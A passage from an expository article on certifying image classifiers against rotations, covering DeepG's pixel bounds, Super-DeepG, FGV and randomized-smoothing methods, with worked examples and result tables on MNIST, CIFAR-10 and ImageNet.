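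3. Pass these limits through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the class scores. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every rival's highest, the label holds throughout the interval.

Their worked example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the digit turns from 0 to 0.785 radians (45°). Bilinear interpolation gives the pixel these values at five sampled angles φ:

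| Angle φ, in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| First line, 1.07 − 0.9φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Corrected line, 0.97 − 0.9φ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

DeepG first fits a straight line as closely as possible beneath the five values. This line isn't yet a valid lower limit, because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel can be brighter than 1. DeepG then calculates how far the line could rise above the true value anywhere in the interval, using a limit on how fast the gap between them can change. For instance, if the gap changes by at most 2 per radian and every angle is within 0.005 radians of a tested one, the gap at any angle is at most 0.01 larger than at the nearest tested angle. In the example, DeepG finds an excess of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so lowering the line by 0.10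 makes it valid at every angle. The same procedure gives a line above the pixel's values.

An older method gave each pixel only a fixed minimum and maximum, ignoring that a single angle determines all the pixels. Suppose one pixel fades steadily from 1 to 0.4 over the interval while another brightens steadily from 0 to 0.6. Their sum is 1 at every angle, and sloping lines preserve this because their slopes cancel. Fixed limits allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.6, so the proof fails if the network's label is correct only when the sum is above 0.8. Shorter intervals also help. Over a tenth of the interval, each pixel changes by only 0.06, so even fixed limits keep the sum between 0.94 and 1.06.

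On MNIST, for turns of up to 30°, fixed limits certified 7.1% of the digits that the network classified correctly, and DeepG certified 87.8%. On CIFAR-10, for turns of up to 10°, the figures were 28.4% and 87.8%. DeepG's CIFAR-10 result leaves little room for improvement, because trying 100 random turns per image fooled the network on another 10.8% of the images. Only 1.4% were neither certified nor fooled. On MNIST, the random turns fooled the network on no digits, so the 12.2% that DeepG did not certify remained undecided.

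### Faster proofs in 2026

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, settled those digits. Their program, Super-DeepG, reorganises DeepG's calculations so that a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once. They ran both programs on 100 test images from each dataset:

| Images | Range | Interval | Clean | Certified | DeepG, per image | Super-DeepG, per image |
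|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 0.13 s |
| MNIST | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 1.9 s |

With 6° intervals, the proof succeeds for 86 of the 98 correctly classified digits, the same 87.8% as in the 2019 results. With 1° intervals it succeeds for all 98, so the network classifies these digits correctly at every angle in the range, and the earlier failures occurred because the proof was too crude. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor.

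Proofs are still difficult to scale to larger networks and images. In 2019, DeepG took 528 seconds per image to check a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for rotations of only 2°. Super-DeepG can handle TinyImageNet, but it certified only 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network with no special training for rotation.

Another tool, FGV, returns to fixed limits and compensates with extremely short intervals. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to suit it, FGV certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10° either way, and the network's clean accuracy was 80.5%. FGV split the 20° range into 100,000 intervals and took about a second per image. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, which was not trained this way, FGV certified no more than 23% of images, however short the intervals, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

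### Majority votes with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, not analyse its layers, so it suits large networks better. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the version that later work on rotation builds on. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a normal distribution to every pixel, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the majority label can't change under any alteration of the image with an ℓ2 size below

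$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

For p = 0.9 this gives r = 1.28σ. An attacker who alters the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. A move of half a standard deviation can lower the winning label's share from 90% to no less than 78%, and lowering it to 50% takes a move of at least 1.28 standard deviations. The program has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of error.

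Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the same idea to angles. They rotate the image by many random angles instead of adding noise to its pixels. With a standard deviation of 30° and p = 0.9, the formula guarantees the same label for rotations of up to 38°. But the proof assumes that the attacker's rotation only shifts the centre of the random angles. For this to be true, a rotation of γ followed by a random rotation of β would have to give exactly the same picture as a single rotation of γ + β.

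Interpolation breaks this assumption, as a row of five pixels shows. Shifting it by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation averages each pair of neighbours:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a pixel to the right | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Another half pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One whole pixel at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows should match, but the ℓ2 distance between them is 0.61. Rotation has the same problem. Two 15° turns blur the picture twice and give a different result from one 30° turn, and turning a picture back doesn't restore the original.

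### Two repairs

Fischer and colleagues add a second round of voting. For each image, they estimate a limit E on the ℓ2 distance between the image turned twice and the image turned once. They then smooth the classifier with pixel noise so that no change smaller than E can alter the label. The image therefore gets the same label whether it is turned twice or once, and the argument about angles holds again. To keep E small, they black out everything outside a central circle and blur the image slightly.

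The two rounds multiply, so each CIFAR-10 image takes 750,000 runs of the network, with 15,000 noisy copies at each of 50 angles. Finding the largest error over all the attacker's angles was too slow for ImageNet, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error over ten random angles. Their ImageNet guarantee therefore covers only attackers who choose angles at random.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, avoid turning the picture twice. They choose closely spaced angles α₁, …, α_N, turn the original once to each of them, and smooth with pixel noise there. This gives a safe distance at each angle, and r is the smallest of them. The label then holds over the whole range if every picture in between is close enough to one of the sampled ones:

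$$\max_{\alpha}\,\min_{i}\;\lVert T_{\alpha}x - T_{\alpha_i}x\rVert_2 \;<\; r,$$

where T_α x is the image turned by α. To bound the left side, they compare pictures at a finer set of angles and add a margin based on how fast the picture can change, much as DeepG does for single pixels. These comparisons don't involve the network, so they are cheap. In one CIFAR-10 setting, with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer ones for each gap, they took under two seconds.

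On 500 test images per dataset, Li and colleagues compared their smoothed networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The "attacked" columns give accuracy under the stronger of two searches for bad angles:

| Images | Range | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 98.6% | 11.0% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 88.6% | 65.4% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
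| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 88.6% | 21.4% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 74.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

These certified accuracies are well above those of Fischer and colleagues, who reached 82% on MNIST for rotations of up to 50°, and 37% and 22% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10° and 30°. Their smoothed networks correctly classified only 43% and 35% of unrotated CIFAR-10 images. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 16%, and only against random rotations.

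On ImageNet, the smoothing that provides the guarantee lowers clean accuracy from 74.4% to 46.2%, and the smoothed network is hardly more accurate under attack than the ordinary one. Certified accuracy is 30.4% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but falls to 20.0% at 1 and 9.8% at 0.25. Certification usually takes under 100 seconds per image on MNIST, under 200 on CIFAR-10, and roughly 200 to 2,000 on ImageNet.

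No later method appears to have beaten the ImageNet result. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG's 65% for rotations of up to 10° is close to smoothing's 70.6%, and its proofs are much faster and have no chance of error. But the two figures come from different networks and test images, so they don't show which method gives tighter proofs.

Recent work on smoothing has moved away from fixed transformations. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) shape the noise according to how an image's nearest neighbours in the training data differ from one another. Their guarantee can cover natural variation that nobody has written down as a formula, but it doesn't translate into a range of angles. They report no results for rotation.

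### What pixel robustness contributes

Both smoothing methods for rotation depend on robustness to pixel changes, though this robustness alone doesn't make a network rotation invariant. It is far too weak to cover a full rotation, but the method of Li and colleagues needs it only across the tiny gaps between sampled angles. The network must still give the right label at every sampled angle. If it labels a cat as a dog at 20°, the proof fails, however robust the network is to noise.

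A test by Balunović and colleagues separates the two contributions, although it uses shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, not rotations:

| Training | Fooled by random shifts | Certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Pixel adversarial | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Augmentation with shifts | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Both | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Augmentation removes most of the failures, while pixel adversarial training alone removes few. Adding pixel training to augmentation lowers the failure rate by only 3 more points but raises the certified share by 30 points. Since few images were failing with augmentation alone, most of that gain is in what DeepG can prove. Balunović and colleagues explain that loose limits on pixel values act like noise in the network's input, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

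Weak pixel robustness may also limit smoothing on ImageNet. With the same settings, Fischer and colleagues certified 50% of images for rotations of up to 30° on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but only 6% on the full dataset. Image size is the same in both, so they attribute the gap to the classifier's limited robustness to pixel noise.

### Turns that the proofs leave out

Most of these certificates start from the original, upright test image and cover rotated copies of it. A deployed system may receive only a rotated copy, and a certificate for that copy may not cover the original, because rotating it back doesn't restore the lost detail. Fischer and colleagues handle this case by computing bounds on every pixel of all the originals that could have produced the received image. For MNIST digits rotated adversarially by up to 10°, they proved for 81% of the images that the original would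 get the same label, taking about 25 seconds per image.

A proof also applies to only one method of rotating an image. DeepG and Super-DeepG treat everything outside the frame as black, so their results don't apply when the corners are filled with a mirror image. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the central circle before classification, which makes the filling irrelevant but discards the corners of every image. All the results above are for bilinear interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation needs a separate proof, which can be simpler because there are only finitely many different rotated images and a program can test them all. Fischer and colleagues mention an earlier tool that did this on ImageNet for rotations of up to 2°, taking 714 seconds per image.

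Proofs can more easily cover small departures from a perfect rotation. When Li and colleagues also allowed brightness changes of up to 20% and pixel changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05, certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° fell from 63.6% to 55.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 26.6% on ImageNet.

Turns in three dimensions need different mathematics. If a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels swings 10° to one side, and the picture's edges are 50 pixels from its centre, objects become about 10% shorter at one edge and 7% taller at the other. No rotation of a flat picture can do this. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the pixel-limit approach to such changes of perspective and applies it to a network that checks whether a runway is visible. When the camera moves to a new position, the proofs require a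 mostly flat subject, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing passing in front of it. They don't cover a dog that turns its head, because the new view shows parts of the dog that aren't in the original picture.
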